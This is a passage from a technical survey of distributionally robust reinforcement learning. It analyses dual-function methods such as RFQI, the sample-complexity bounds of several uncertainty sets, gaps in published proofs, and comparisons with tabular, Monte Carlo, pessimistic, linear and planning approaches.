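With a penalty, the designer can keep λ away from zero, but with a hard radius λ is a learned function, and the loss can grow without bound as λ shrinks. Suppose η exceeds V(s') by 1. The KL term λ exp((η − V(s'))/λ − 1) is then 1 at λ = 1, about 810 at λ = 0.1, and about 9 million at λ = 0.05. The contraction lemma needs one Lipschitz constant for all the functions in the class, and none exists if λ can be arbitrarily small. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply either, because it needs a bounded loss. The problem is milder for chi-square, whose term grows like 1/λ.

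Small multipliers aren't rare either. If every possible next state has the same value, the adversary can gain nothing, so the best λ is zero. It is also zero when the radius is so large that the adversary can move all the probability to the worst possible next state.

Ghosh and colleagues handle this by assuming that the dual variables lie in a bounded set on which the loss is bounded and, for KL, that the best multiplier has a positive lower bound. The KL assumption is false in both of the cases just described.

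We can instead impose a floor λ₀ on the multiplier λ and bound the resulting error. The penalised value never falls when λ rises, since a larger penalty only restrains the adversary. Raising λ from its best value to λ₀ therefore understates the worst-case value by at most the increase in λρ, which is no more than ρλ₀. With ρ = 0.2, a floor of 2 adds an error of at most 0.4 per update and limits the exponential factor to exp(5), or about 148. A floor of 0.5 adds an error of at most 0.1, but the limit on the factor is then about 485 million.

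An upper limit on the multiplier can also cause errors. Ghosh and colleagues' KL formula caps the multiplier at the horizon H, which is the number of steps in a task and therefore the highest possible value. But the best multiplier grows without limit as the radius ρ shrinks. For pair A with H = 10 and ρ = 0.01, it is about 23, and capping it at 10 lowers the computed worst-case value from 6.75 to 6.59. As ρ goes to zero, the capped formula tends to 6.69 instead of the ordinary expectation of 7.2. A limit of H/ρ would avoid this error.

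### Checking the constants for a hard radius

In Ghosh and colleagues' analysis, the distance affects the error only through a bound B on the loss. The average dual error is of the order of B√(log(|F||G|/δ)/N) + ε_dual, and the number of samples grows with B². The paper gives these values, up to constant factors:

| Distance | B | H = 10, ρ = 0.2 | H = 10, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | H min(H, 1/ρ) | 50 | 100 |
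| Chi-square | H(1 + √ρ) | 14.5 | 11 |
| KL | Hρ | 2 | 0.1 |

The total variation constant is valid but loose, since clipping the dual function brings it down to at most H.

The KL constant cannot be right. It implies that cutting the radius ρ from 0.2 to 0.01 would reduce the required data by a factor of 400, and that the agent would need no data at zero radius. But zero radius is ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs data. The error comes from leaving out the first term of the objective λ log E[exp(−V(s')/λ)] + λρ. Since λ is at most H, the second term is at most Hρ, but the first can be as large as H in magnitude. Including it gives H(1 + ρ), which does not vanish at zero radius.

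This repair is still not enough, and the chi-square constant has the same flaw. Both constants bound the one-number formulas, in which the expectation has already been taken, but ERM averages the two-function loss over single records. For the robot that falls once in a thousand steps, with a KL radius of 0.2, the worst model raises the probability of a fall to about 0.063, and the best multiplier is about 2.4. At the best dual variables, the loss on a recorded fall is about 138, while the printed constant is 2 and the repaired one is 12. A valid constant must include the exponential factor set by the floor on λ.

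Ghosh and colleagues' comparison table also gives reason for caution. For tabular problems, it lists a KL lower bound from earlier work that scales as 1/ρ², where ρ is the radius, next to their upper bound, which scales as ρ². With 100 state-action pairs and a smallest transition probability of 0.01, the upper bound is below the lower bound for every radius under 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

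### What the tabular results show

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give a more reliable picture for problems whose states fit in a table. They sample every pair equally often from a generative model, estimate P°, and plan with the estimate. Their bounds depend on p, the smallest positive transition probability under P°. For radii up to 1, the number of samples that is enough for a policy loss of ε is, up to constants and logarithms, the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²), multiplied by

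min{ exp(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p } + √ρ/(1 − γ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The next table compares this factor with the corresponding lower bound, for γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01. The last column has the factor ρ² from Ghosh and colleagues' KL bound. Its baseline is different, so only its trend is comparable.

| ρ | Enough samples (Wang and colleagues) | Necessary samples | Ghosh and colleagues' factor |
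|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 8.4 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 2.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 210 | 27 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the requirement returns to the ordinary rate once the radius falls below both (1 − γ)² and p. At moderate radii, a wide gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

Above ρ = log(1/p), or 4.6 in this example, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst possible next state. The agent then only has to learn which next states are possible, which takes on the order of |S||A|/p samples, whatever the accuracy ε. Such a radius is rarely useful, because the agent must treat any action that could cause a fall as certain to cause one, whether the chance is one in two or one in a hundred.

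The earliest tabular bounds that Wang and colleagues list contain a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9. Later work replaced it with powers of 1/p, in line with the two limits on the likelihood ratio. This change helps less in the large state spaces RPQ was designed for, because 1/p is at least a million if a noisy step can end in any of a million states.

### States that the nominal model never visits

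A KL or chi-square set contains only models whose next states are all possible under P°, because any other model is at an infinite distance. If the robot never falls from a given posture in the simulator, the set contains no model in which it does, however large the radius. In a simulator without noise, each state-action pair has only one possible next state, so the set contains only the nominal model and the robust policy is the ordinary one.

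Total variation has no such restriction, but the agent then has to value states that are missing from the data. Ghosh and colleagues assume at first that every model in the set allows only next states that are possible under P°. They say that a set of fail states with zero reward guarantees this for total variation, but strictly it does not, because the worst model for pair A puts probability on a fail state that P° never reaches from that pair. The fail-state assumption works because the value of that state is known.

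The same detail affects the penalised problem. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar allow only models whose next states are possible under P°, yet their total variation formula sets the lowest value to zero. For pair A with λ = 9, moving probability from the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 2 lowers the value by 8 per unit moved but adds a penalty of 9, so the restricted adversary leaves the model unchanged and the value is 7.2. The formula caps the values at 9 and gives 6.7, which is correct if the adversary can also move probability to the fail state.

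Another option is to change the nominal model so that every next state has a positive probability. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* does this for its tabular KL and chi-square sets by adding a small constant to the count of every next state. For example, if there are three possible states and all ten recorded steps end upright, adding 1 to each count gives estimated probabilities of 11/13 for upright and 1/13 for each of the other two states. This works in a small table, but with a trillion states the added counts would far outweigh the data.

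### Wasserstein distance and integral probability metrics

φ-divergences ignore how similar two states are. Moving probability from "upright" to "leaning slightly" costs as much as moving it to "on the ground" if the nominal probabilities are the same. The Wasserstein distance charges for how far the probability travels: it is the lowest average distance d(s', y) over all ways of moving the probability that turn P° into P.

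Its dual has a different form. At a price of λ per unit of distance, the adversary sends the probability at s' to the state y with the lowest V(y) + λd(s', y). The worst-case value is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over y of (V(y) + λd(s', y)) ] − λρ }.

The Wasserstein dual has no shift η, because moving probability between states never changes its total. The expectation under P° is again outermost, so ERM could learn a single dual function λ(s, a). The slope of the loss on one record with respect to λ is at most the larger of ρ and the greatest distance between two states, even at λ = 0, so the contraction argument would still apply. The obstacle is computational, because each record requires a search over states y, including regions where no data constrain V.

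If every two different states are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is the total variation distance. If the lowest value is also zero, the inner minimum is the smaller of V(s') and λ, and the formula reduces to the one RFQI uses. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* analyses Wasserstein sets only with this distance between states, so we can infer little from its result about distances that reflect the geometry of the states. The paper proves sample sizes of the same order for total variation, Wasserstein, KL and chi-square, but its radii shrink as a state-action pair gets more data, because the sets are meant to account for limited data rather than a change of environment.

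An integral probability metric compares two models by the largest difference in expected value over a chosen class of functions. If that class contains V, no model within radius ρ can lower the expected value of V by more than ρ. If some model in the set lowers it by exactly ρ, the worst-case value is E[V(s')] − ρ, so there is no inner problem to solve and no dual function to learn.

*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* uses such a metric for linear models, where the transition distribution of each state-action pair is a sum of d unknown components weighted by the pair's features. Each component has its own uncertainty set, so the adversary's choices are linked across pairs that share features. The robust update stays linear in the features, which avoids the completeness problem. The number of records needed grows with d and with the number of feature directions the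 optimal policy uses, not with the number of states.

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar also mention an algorithm by Zhou and colleagues (2023) for integral probability metrics. It is an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together. The guarantees of Panaganti and colleagues and of Ghosh and colleagues cover only φ-divergences, so neither extends the dual-function bound to a Wasserstein set with a general distance.

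## What happens when the data are gathered while learning?

Every bound so far treats the dataset as given, but an agent that explores produces its own data. Suppose the walking robot learns in its simulator in episodes of H time steps and updates its policy after each one. If it falls during a long stride in the first episode, it may take only short strides in the second. Later records then depend on earlier ones, and the distribution of the records changes from episode to episode.

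The proof of the bound for independent samples fails in two places when the data are gathered while learning. Symmetrisation relies on swapping one record without affecting the others, but swapping the fall for a successful stride would change the second policy and so every record after it. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't apply for the same reason.

### Concentration without independence

For fixed f, g and one step of the task, let ℓₜ be the dual loss on the record from episode t, and let mₜ be its expected value given all earlier episodes. Those episodes determine the policy for episode t, so mₜ is the expected loss under that policy's distribution. The difference ℓₜ − mₜ has mean zero given the earlier episodes, so these differences form a martingale difference sequence. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same bound on their average as Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent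 variables.

A union bound over all pairs of functions then works as before, and the elementary calculation still gives an error of 0.18 for a million records. But this error is now an average over all the policies that collected the data, and the next policy may visit different states. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* proves a bound of this kind with Freedman's inequality, a martingale counterpart of Bernstein's.

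Infinite classes need a replacement for Rademacher complexity. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari introduced one in 2010, sequential Rademacher complexity, in which each record may depend on the earlier coin tosses:

R_seq(G) = max over rules x of the average over signs of { max over g in G of (1/N) Σₜ σₜ g(xₜ(σ₁, …, σₜ₋₁)) }.

The rule x represents the worst way data collection could depend on the past. Symmetrisation works for this quantity, again with a factor of two.

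For some classes, the sequential complexity is much larger than the ordinary complexity. Suppose state-action pairs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each dual function is 8 to the left of some threshold and 10 from the threshold onwards. On 10,000 fixed points these functions form only 10,001 patterns, so by Massart's lemma the ordinary complexity is at most 0.043. Now suppose the rule searches by halves, starting at the midpoint and moving left after a positive sign and right after a negative one. Some threshold then gives 10 at every positive sign and 8 at every negative sign, so the sequential complexity is 1 for any number of records, as high as for the class of all functions with values between 8 and 10.

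Linear functions avoid this problem. Each sign is independent of everything before it, so the products between different records still average to zero, and the same proof gives the bound W/√N. Massart's bound for finite classes also still holds. The analyses of online robust learning below assume finite classes, so they do not need the sequential version.

### Adding online data to an offline dataset

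HyTQ, the second algorithm of Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, starts with an offline dataset and adds to it. It solves the penalised total variation problem for tasks with H steps. In each iteration, it runs the current greedy policy on the nominal model and adds one record per step, then repeats the dual fit and the regression on all the old and new records.

Gathering data while learning allows a weaker coverage condition. The offline data need to cover only the optimal robust policy π\* on the nominal model, because underestimates matter only along that policy's path. The new records control overestimates because they come from the learned policies. If the regression overestimates a rarely recorded action, the next policy takes that action and the next fit includes the result.

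In the earlier example with 10,000 state-action pairs, covering every policy required a density ratio of at least 1,000. But if half of the offline records at each step come from π\*, the ratio for π\* alone is at most 2.

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar give a bound on the loss of order V_max(λ + V_max) log(|F||G|)/√N, where V_max is the highest possible value. It limits the total loss over all iterations, so it is a statement about the average policy. Ghosh and colleagues restate the total for bilinear models, in which the average Bellman error is an inner product of two vectors of length d:

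max{C, 1} (λ + H) √(d³H²K),

where K is the number of iterations and C measures how well the offline data cover π\*. With H = λ = d = 10 and C = 2, the average loss falls below 1 after about 160 million iterations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The dimension d has to be finite because new data only help if the agent eventually runs out of new ways to be wrong.

However, HyTQ is a weak test of dual-function learning, because in this penalised problem it could cap the values at λ instead of fitting a dual function.

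### Learning with no offline data

RFL-φ, which Ghosh and colleagues published in December 2025, starts with no data. They measure its performance by regret, the sum over K episodes of the worst-case value of π\* minus the worst-case value of the policy used in that episode. Regret measures how much worse than π\* each policy would do if it met its worst model. It isn't reward lost during training, because the robot only ever experiences the nominal model.

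The algorithm maintains a confidence set, which contains the candidates that the data have not yet ruled out. Each episode has four steps.

1. From the confidence set, pick the candidate with the highest estimated value at the starting state.
2. Run its greedy policy for one episode and add one record for each step of the task.
3. For every candidate, fit a dual function by ERM on all the records so far.
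4. Use that dual function to compute the regression targets. Keep the candidate if its total squared error at every step is within β of the lowest error in F.

Picking the highest estimate is a form of optimism. If the set contains the optimal robust value Q\*, the chosen candidate's estimate is at least as high as the worst-case value of π\*. Suppose the best worst-case value is 8, the candidate's estimate is 9, and its policy would achieve 5 under its worst model. The overestimate of 4 must come from gaps between the candidate and its own robust update at states along the policy's path. Running the policy gathers data at those states, which eventually rule out the candidate. If the policy achieves 8 instead, the agent loses nothing by following it.

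The third step makes this algorithm impractical. With log|F| = 100, it would require about 10⁴³ dual fits per episode.

### The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension

The regret stays small only if the agent can't be badly wrong somewhere new in every episode. Ghosh and colleagues measure this with the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, adapted from one that Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. It is defined in terms of the robust Bellman residuals f_h − Tf_{h+1}, the gaps between a candidate's values at step h and the robust update of its values at the next step.

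Consider the distributions over state-action pairs that different policies produce at one step. A distribution is independent of earlier ones at scale ε if some residual averages more than ε under it, although the squares of its averages under the earlier ones add up to at most ε². The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of its predecessors at some scale of at least ε. (Ghosh and colleagues' printed definition is slightly different, but their proof needs this one.)

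For example, suppose each policy takes the robot to ground with a single slope x, between 0.1 and 1, and every residual has the form wx for some number w. A new slope is independent of the earlier ones only if x² exceeds the sum of their squares, so adding it more than doubles the sum. The sum starts at 0.01 or more and exceeds 1 after at most eight slopes, at which point no other slope can be independent. The dimension is therefore at most 8, even if there are a million possible slopes. If the residual at each of those slopes could take any value regardless of the others, the dimension would be at least a million.

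### The regret bound

With d for the dimension, Theorem 1 of Ghosh and colleagues states that the regret is at most of the order of

√(dH²B²K) + ε_dual,

up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here B bounds the dual loss on one record. The average regret per episode then shrinks like 1/√K, so a policy drawn at random from the K episodes is eventually a good one. For total variation, they set B = H min{H, 1/ρ}. The number of recorded steps needed for an average loss of α is then of the order of

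H⁵ (min{H, 1/ρ})² d log(|F||G|T/δ)/α²,

where T = KH is the total number of steps.

If H = 10, ρ = 0.2, d = 10, α = 1 and the logarithm is 200, this comes to 5 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. Clipping the dual functions reduces B from 50 to 10, which lowers the total to 200 million steps.

The bound is loose for problems whose states fit in a table. Both d and log(|F||G|) are then roughly the number of state-action pairs, so the bound grows with the square of that number. The tabular algorithm of Lu and colleagues needs on the order of H³ min{H, 1/ρ}|S||A|/α² steps. For 100 pairs and the same H and ρ, that is 50,000 times fewer than the bound gives.

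Like RFQI, the total variation version needs fail states, but online learning adds another reason for them. Without fail states, the adversary could send the robot to states that never occur in the simulator, and the robot could not learn what to do there however much it explored. Ghosh and colleagues note that learning can then require exponentially many samples.

### Two gaps in the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on a lemma about the dual error when a single policy π collects the data and the error is measured under π's own distribution. In episode k, the proof applies the lemma to the current policy π_k, as if π_k had collected kH records. But each step of the task has only k records, and they come from k different policies.

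Suppose the first 999 policies keep the robot on dry ground and the 1,000th takes it onto ice. The data contain at most one record of ice at any step, so the fitted dual function can be badly wrong there. Applying the lemma in this way would imply that the error shrinks as if all the records were from ice.

The martingale bound partly solves this problem by showing that the dual function is accurate on average over past policies. The Bellman–Eluder dimension can then extend this guarantee to the next policy, but only with a wider confidence set, because Q\* matches its regression targets only up to the dual error. The squares of these errors can add up to order √K. If β is that large, the same counting argument gives regret of order K^(3/4) instead of √K, and halving the average loss would take 16 times as many episodes instead of four times as many. The convergence rate in the offline analysis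 slows in the same way when F is closed only under the exact operator T.

The other gap is in how the proof of Theorem 1 handles the dual approximation error. The lemma allows an error of ε_dual for every policy and candidate, so this error can recur at every step of every episode. The proof divides it by KH without explanation, which leaves a single ε_dual after summing over all steps and episodes. Without that division, the term is KHε_dual.

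In the earlier example with constant dual functions, ε_dual was 0.2. With H = 10 and a million episodes, the term in the printed theorem adds 0.2 to the total regret, while the corrected term adds as much as 2 million, or 2 per episode. An inadequate class of dual functions can therefore cause a loss that no amount of exploration removes. The correction doesn't change the sample size above, because Ghosh and colleagues derive it assuming ε_dual = 0.

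Another step in the proof needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. The proof adds up residuals along the policy's path under its worst-case model, then switches to its path under the nominal model. As in the analysis of RFQI, total variation with a fail state justifies this switch for the absolute values of the residuals. But the dimension uses signed averages, in which positive and negative residuals can cancel.

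### A test on CartPole

Ghosh and colleagues tested a neural-network version on CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. They trained each agent for 500 episodes on the normal physics and then changed the conditions. They compared this version with DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, and two versions of GOLF, an optimistic, non-robust algorithm.

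| Change at test time | Robust agent | Without robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Push weaker by 40–80% | returns of about 150–400 | DQN below about 260, GOLF mostly 60–380 |
| Pole length 25–200% of normal | close to 500 | best method about 330–480 |
| 20–50% of actions replaced at random | 15–30% above the best other method | — |

These averages cover three training runs, and the robust agent used the best-performing radius for each type of change.

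Unlike the agent in the theorem, which explores by optimism over a confidence set, the agent in this test explores by taking random actions some of the time. Its dual network also minimises the square of the dual loss on each record, which pushes the loss towards zero instead of towards its lowest value. The square is zero when g = 0, and the printed regression target then becomes the ordinary one, r + γV(s'), so a perfectly trained dual network could leave the agent with no robustness.

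CartPole is also too simple to test the dual function. Its physics are deterministic, so the exact worst-case value with a fail state is (1 − ρ)V(s'), and robustness only lowers the discount factor γ. At ρ = 0.6, the radius used for random actions, γ would drop from 0.99 to about 0.4. The table shows a real improvement, but it can't be credited to the method that the theorem analyses.

### Several agents

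Suppose several robots share a warehouse and have different goals. In a general-sum robust Markov game, each of m agents has its own reward, radius and worst-case model. Since no single policy is best for everyone, the aim is to find an equilibrium, a joint policy under which no agent can improve its own worst-case value by changing only its own policy.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, from September 2026, covers three kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by deciding to deviate before seeing its recommendation.

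In its algorithm, RoMEX-φ, every agent has its own dual function, which depends on the state and all the agents' actions. Four robots with two actions each have 16 joint actions, and the best η for one robot can differ between them. The dual function also depends on the joint policy under consideration. The value of the next state is now the expected value under that policy, because one agent can't choose the others' actions to maximise it.

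In each episode, RoMEX-φ evaluates every candidate joint policy by working backwards from the last step, using a dual fit and a regression. An agent's score for a policy is its estimated worst-case value minus a penalty for poor fit to the data. These scores define a game in which each agent's move is to choose a whole policy. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of this game, runs it for one episode and adds the resulting records to the data. Computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable, but the other two kinds of equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game.

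The total equilibrium gap over K episodes is at most of the order of

d√K + Hd + HB²√(K log(|F||G||Π|KHm/δ)) + ε_dual.

Here d is the robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient, which measures how well small residuals on past data guarantee accurate values for the next policy. Π is the set of candidate joint policies. As in the single-agent theorem, ε_dual appears only once, although the dual error can recur in every episode. For total variation, the resulting sample size also includes a coefficient, absent from the single-agent theorem, for the mismatch between worst-case and nominal paths.

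The formula has no explicit term for the number of states, but it can still depend on that number through Π. With two agents, two actions each, 1,000 states and 10 steps, the set of all deterministic joint policies has log|Π| ≈ 13,900, which doubles when the number of states doubles. Only a restricted set of policies avoids this dependence, and the agents then have an equilibrium only among the policies in that set.

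In the experiment's game, four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. The probability of falling into a trap is 0.6 times the share of agents that take the risk. A shift of 0.4 raises this factor to 1, so the trap is certain if everyone takes the risk. Agents trained with ρ = 0.3 earned 0.338 on the nominal model, compared with 0.392 for agents trained without robustness. After the shift, the robust agents earned 0.277 and the others 0.063.

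In a separate test of different training radii, the return after the same shift was 0.214 at ρ = 0.1 and between 0.254 and 0.262 for radii from 0.2 to 0.5. The differences among the larger radii mean little because the standard deviations were about 0.14.

The agents in these tests learned independently, without the equilibrium step. Their dual networks estimated the highest and lowest next-state values, and the regression target subtracted ρ times the difference between them from the ordinary value. For pair A with ρ = 0.2, this gives 7.2 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, the correct worst case. If the best outcome has a probability below ρ, the result is too low, because the adversary has to take the remaining probability from outcomes that are worth less.

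## How does the method compare with other ways of handling the worst case?

RFQI solves the inner problems by fitting one function to recorded steps. Other methods estimate the model and solve each problem separately, draw extra samples, or assume a structure that leaves fewer problems to solve. These methods need different data and have different guarantees.

### Estimating the model in a table

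If the states fit in a table, a learner can estimate P° from samples and solve every inner problem exactly. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* analyses one such algorithm, distributionally robust value iteration, which uses a simulator to sample every state-action pair equally often.

For total variation, the number of samples that guarantees a policy loss of at most ε is, up to constants and logarithms,

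|S||A| / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/ρ }.

The paper proves a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. The table compares the two sample requirements for γ = 0.9 and also includes the factor 1/ρ² from RFQI's printed sample size.

| ρ | Tabular requirement relative to ordinary learning | RFQI's factor 1/ρ² |
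|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 |

Under total variation, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and it needs fewer when the radius is large. One reason is that robustness adds a further discount, which narrows the range of values from 10 to at most 3.6 when ρ = 0.2, and averages over a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate.

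These rates imply that the 1/ρ² factor in RFQI's sample size comes from the proof rather than the problem. If smaller radii made the problem harder, the tabular sample requirement would also grow as ρ shrinks, but it is flat below ρ = 0.1. The tabular result can't establish this for RFQI on its own, because it concerns a different algorithm with better data. However, clipping the dual function removes the factor from RFQI's own bound, which shows that the factor comes from the proof.

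Panaganti and colleagues compare their sample size with the tabular rate known in 2022, which they give as |S|²|A|/(ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²). They say that if log(|F||G|) is about |S||A|, RFQI recovers this rate and saves a factor of |S|. This comparison overstates how well RFQI does. It leaves out the coverage constant C. If the data are uniform over all state-action pairs and some policy is certain to be at one particular pair at some step, then √C = |S||A|, and the bound grows as the cube of the number of pairs. Their ε is also a fraction of the highest possible return, whereas the tabular ε is an absolute loss, which hides another factor of 1/(1 − γ)². *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* also lists one of the two tabular results they cite, by Panaganti and Kalathil, without the factor 1/ρ².

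Chi-square sets behave differently. The sufficient number of samples is of the order of

|S||A|(1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

and for radii near 1 the lower bound has the same order. Robust learning then needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning. For very large radii, the lower bound is |S||A|ρ/ε², which grows without limit.

The choice of distance strongly affects how much an error in the estimated probability of a rare event changes the worst case. Suppose the robot falls with a small probability p. A chi-square adversary can raise this to p + √(ρp(1 − p)). With ρ = 1, a nominal probability of 0.001 becomes 0.033, and 0.002 becomes 0.047, so an error of 0.001 in the estimate changes the worst case by 0.014. A total variation adversary adds ρ whatever p is, so the same error changes the worst case by 0.001.

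### Multilevel Monte Carlo

A learner with a simulator can also estimate each worst-case value directly from sampled next states, without building a model. These estimates suffer from the same bias that affects single records. Let W_n be the worst-case value computed from n sampled next states, treating their frequencies as the true probabilities. For pair A with ρ = 0.2, the correct value is 5.2, but the average of W_n is 5.76 for one next state, 5.43 for two, 5.25 for four and 5.21 for eight.

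Multilevel Monte Carlo removes this bias by estimating the corrections between successive sample sizes. The correct value is

average of W₁ + Σₖ average of (W_{2n} − W_n), with n = 2ᵏ and k = 0, 1, 2, …

For pair A, the first three corrections are −0.33, −0.18 and −0.04. The method computes only one correction per update. It picks a level k at random with probability pₖ, draws 2ᵏ⁺¹ next states, computes the difference at that level and divides it by pₖ. On average, this division exactly makes up for the skipped levels. The method needs no dual function, because each W_n comes from a small one-variable problem that sorting can solve.

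The choice of pₖ must balance the expected number of draws against the variance. If pₖ halves with each level, every level adds the same amount to the expected number of draws, so with infinitely many levels that number is infinite. If pₖ falls faster, the rare high levels get such large weights that the variance can be infinite for total variation. Wang, Zou and Wang, in their 2024 paper on model-free robust learning, set a highest level, which makes the number of draws finite but leaves a small bias, about 0.01 for pair A if the largest sample has eight next states. They prove finite-sample bounds for total variation, chi-square and KL sets.

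The method has to draw many next states from the same state-action pair, which is possible with a simulator that can be reset to any state but not with a log of a real robot. Its guarantees are for tables that store one value for each state-action pair.

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned simulator instead. It trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data, to produce next states for a given state and action. Generating several next states per pair makes it possible to use the one-number KL formula despite its logarithm, so the method needs only one dual function. The estimate depends on how well the VAE imitates P°, and it still slightly overstates the worst-case value because the number of generated states is finite.

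Their paper also directly tests replacing many one-number problems with one function. On Pendulum, a task in which a motor swings a rod upright, they trained one version with a dual function and another that solved the problem for each pair separately. Training took 4.7 minutes for 10,000 steps with the dual function and 260 minutes for 8,000 steps with the separate problems. The two versions were about equally robust to changes in the rod's mass and length.

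### Pessimism about the data as well as the environment

RFQI's guarantee requires data that cover every policy. The method in *Double Pessimism Is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu, Zhang and Zhong, 2023) requires coverage only for the optimal robust policy. It first fits a transition model and builds a confidence set of models consistent with the data. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, where the worst case is taken over every nominal model in the confidence set and every model within distance ρ of that nominal model.

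For the long stride with ρ = 0.1, suppose the data determine the next-state distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.05. This uncertainty adds to ρ, so the adversary can move 0.15 of probability from "upright" to "on the ground", and the value falls to 6.7 instead of 7.2. If the data contain no jumps on ice, the confidence set for that action contains every distribution, so the action gets the lowest possible value and the policy avoids it. RFQI in its theoretical form has no such mechanism, so a regression error can make an unrecorded action look attractive.

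The policy loss shrinks like 1/√N if the data cover the optimal robust policy under every model in the uncertainty set. This condition involves only one policy, but it can be hard to meet, since under some of these models the policy may spend most of its time in states that are rare in the data. With total variation and a fail state, the policy visits no state except the fail state more often under the worst-case model than under P°, but the condition also applies to models in the set that move probability to any of the other states.

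Fitting the model is the main difficulty. For a walking robot, the model has to predict a joint distribution over all angles and speeds, whereas RFQI only has to predict a value and a quantile. The final search runs over policies, the confidence set and the uncertainty set together, which is also a hard optimisation problem for a large class of models.

### Linear models

In the linear models described earlier, every pair's next-state distribution mixes d shared components, each with its own uncertainty set. For a robot, one component might describe steps on firm ground and another steps on ice. If the known weights φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a) sum to one and every component has radius ρ, the worst-case value of a pair is

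φ₁(s, a)w₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)w_d,

where wᵢ is the worst-case value of component i. There are now d inner problems, however many states there are, so d numbers replace the dual function.

Least squares can solve the dual problem for each component from ordinary records. For a fixed η, we regress the capped value min(V(s'), η) on the weights, and the i-th coefficient estimates the average capped value under component i. With a fail state, subtracting ρη from this estimate gives the dual objective for that component. We then choose the best η for each component separately.

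The linear adversary is weaker than RFQI's. Suppose ρ = 0.2, the two components have the distributions of pairs A and B, and a third pair mixes them equally. Under the linear adversary, the third pair's worst-case value is (5.2 + 4.4)/2 = 4.8. An adversary with a separate budget for that pair would take the full 0.2 of probability from the outcome worth 10, lowering the value to 4.6. The linear set avoids this extra caution, but it describes how the real environment can change well only if the features are right.

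*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) uses such a model but replaces the radius with a penalty. With total variation and a lowest value of zero, this again requires only ordinary regression on capped values. In a small simulated problem with randomly chosen actions and an offline dataset of size 100, the paper's algorithm, R2PVI, did worse than the non-robust PEVI when the test environment was close to the nominal one, but better after a large shift. Smaller penalties gave more robust policies, as the theory predicts.

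### Searching for the worst case while acting

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and searches for the worst case at each decision. The method starts with an ordinary policy, its value function and a learned transition model. Before the agent acts, a planner simulates several action sequences. After each predicted step, it uses one to three gradient steps to move the predicted next state towards lower value, within a fixed distance. This is a local version of the search over states that makes dual-function learning with Wasserstein sets computationally demanding.

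The user can choose the radius after training. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, a range of values up to 0.075 worked well, but performance declined at 0.12. With the method, return fell less when the mass or friction changed in Hopper, or when the damping or gear ratio of a robot arm changed in Reacher. The method also needed a rule that stops the simulation wherever several learned models disagree. Without that rule, return in Reacher was lower than the unmodified agent's.

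With a one-step simulation, the planner applies a single robust Bellman update to the ordinary value function. In the tests, the planner was more robust with longer simulations, but these have no formal guarantee because it never learns the robust value. Herremans and colleagues did not compare their method with RFQI.

| Method | Data it needs | What it fits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Offline records that cover every policy | Values and a dual function | Bound on policy loss for large state spaces |
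| Tabular value iteration | Equal samples for every pair | A table of transition probabilities | Optimal rate for total variation |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Repeated draws from any pair | A table of values | Finite-sample bound |
| Double pessimism | Offline records that cover the optimal robust policy under every model in the set | A transition model and a confidence set | Loss of order 1/√N |
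| Linear robust models | Offline records and known features | A few coefficients | Bound that depends on d |
| Adversarial planning | A trained agent with a transition model | Nothing further | None |

### How the tested version of RFQI departs from the theory

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI with neural networks. Their implementation uses two value networks with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and a dual network with two layers of 64 units. The rest of the implementation follows batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method that considers only actions similar to those in the dataset.

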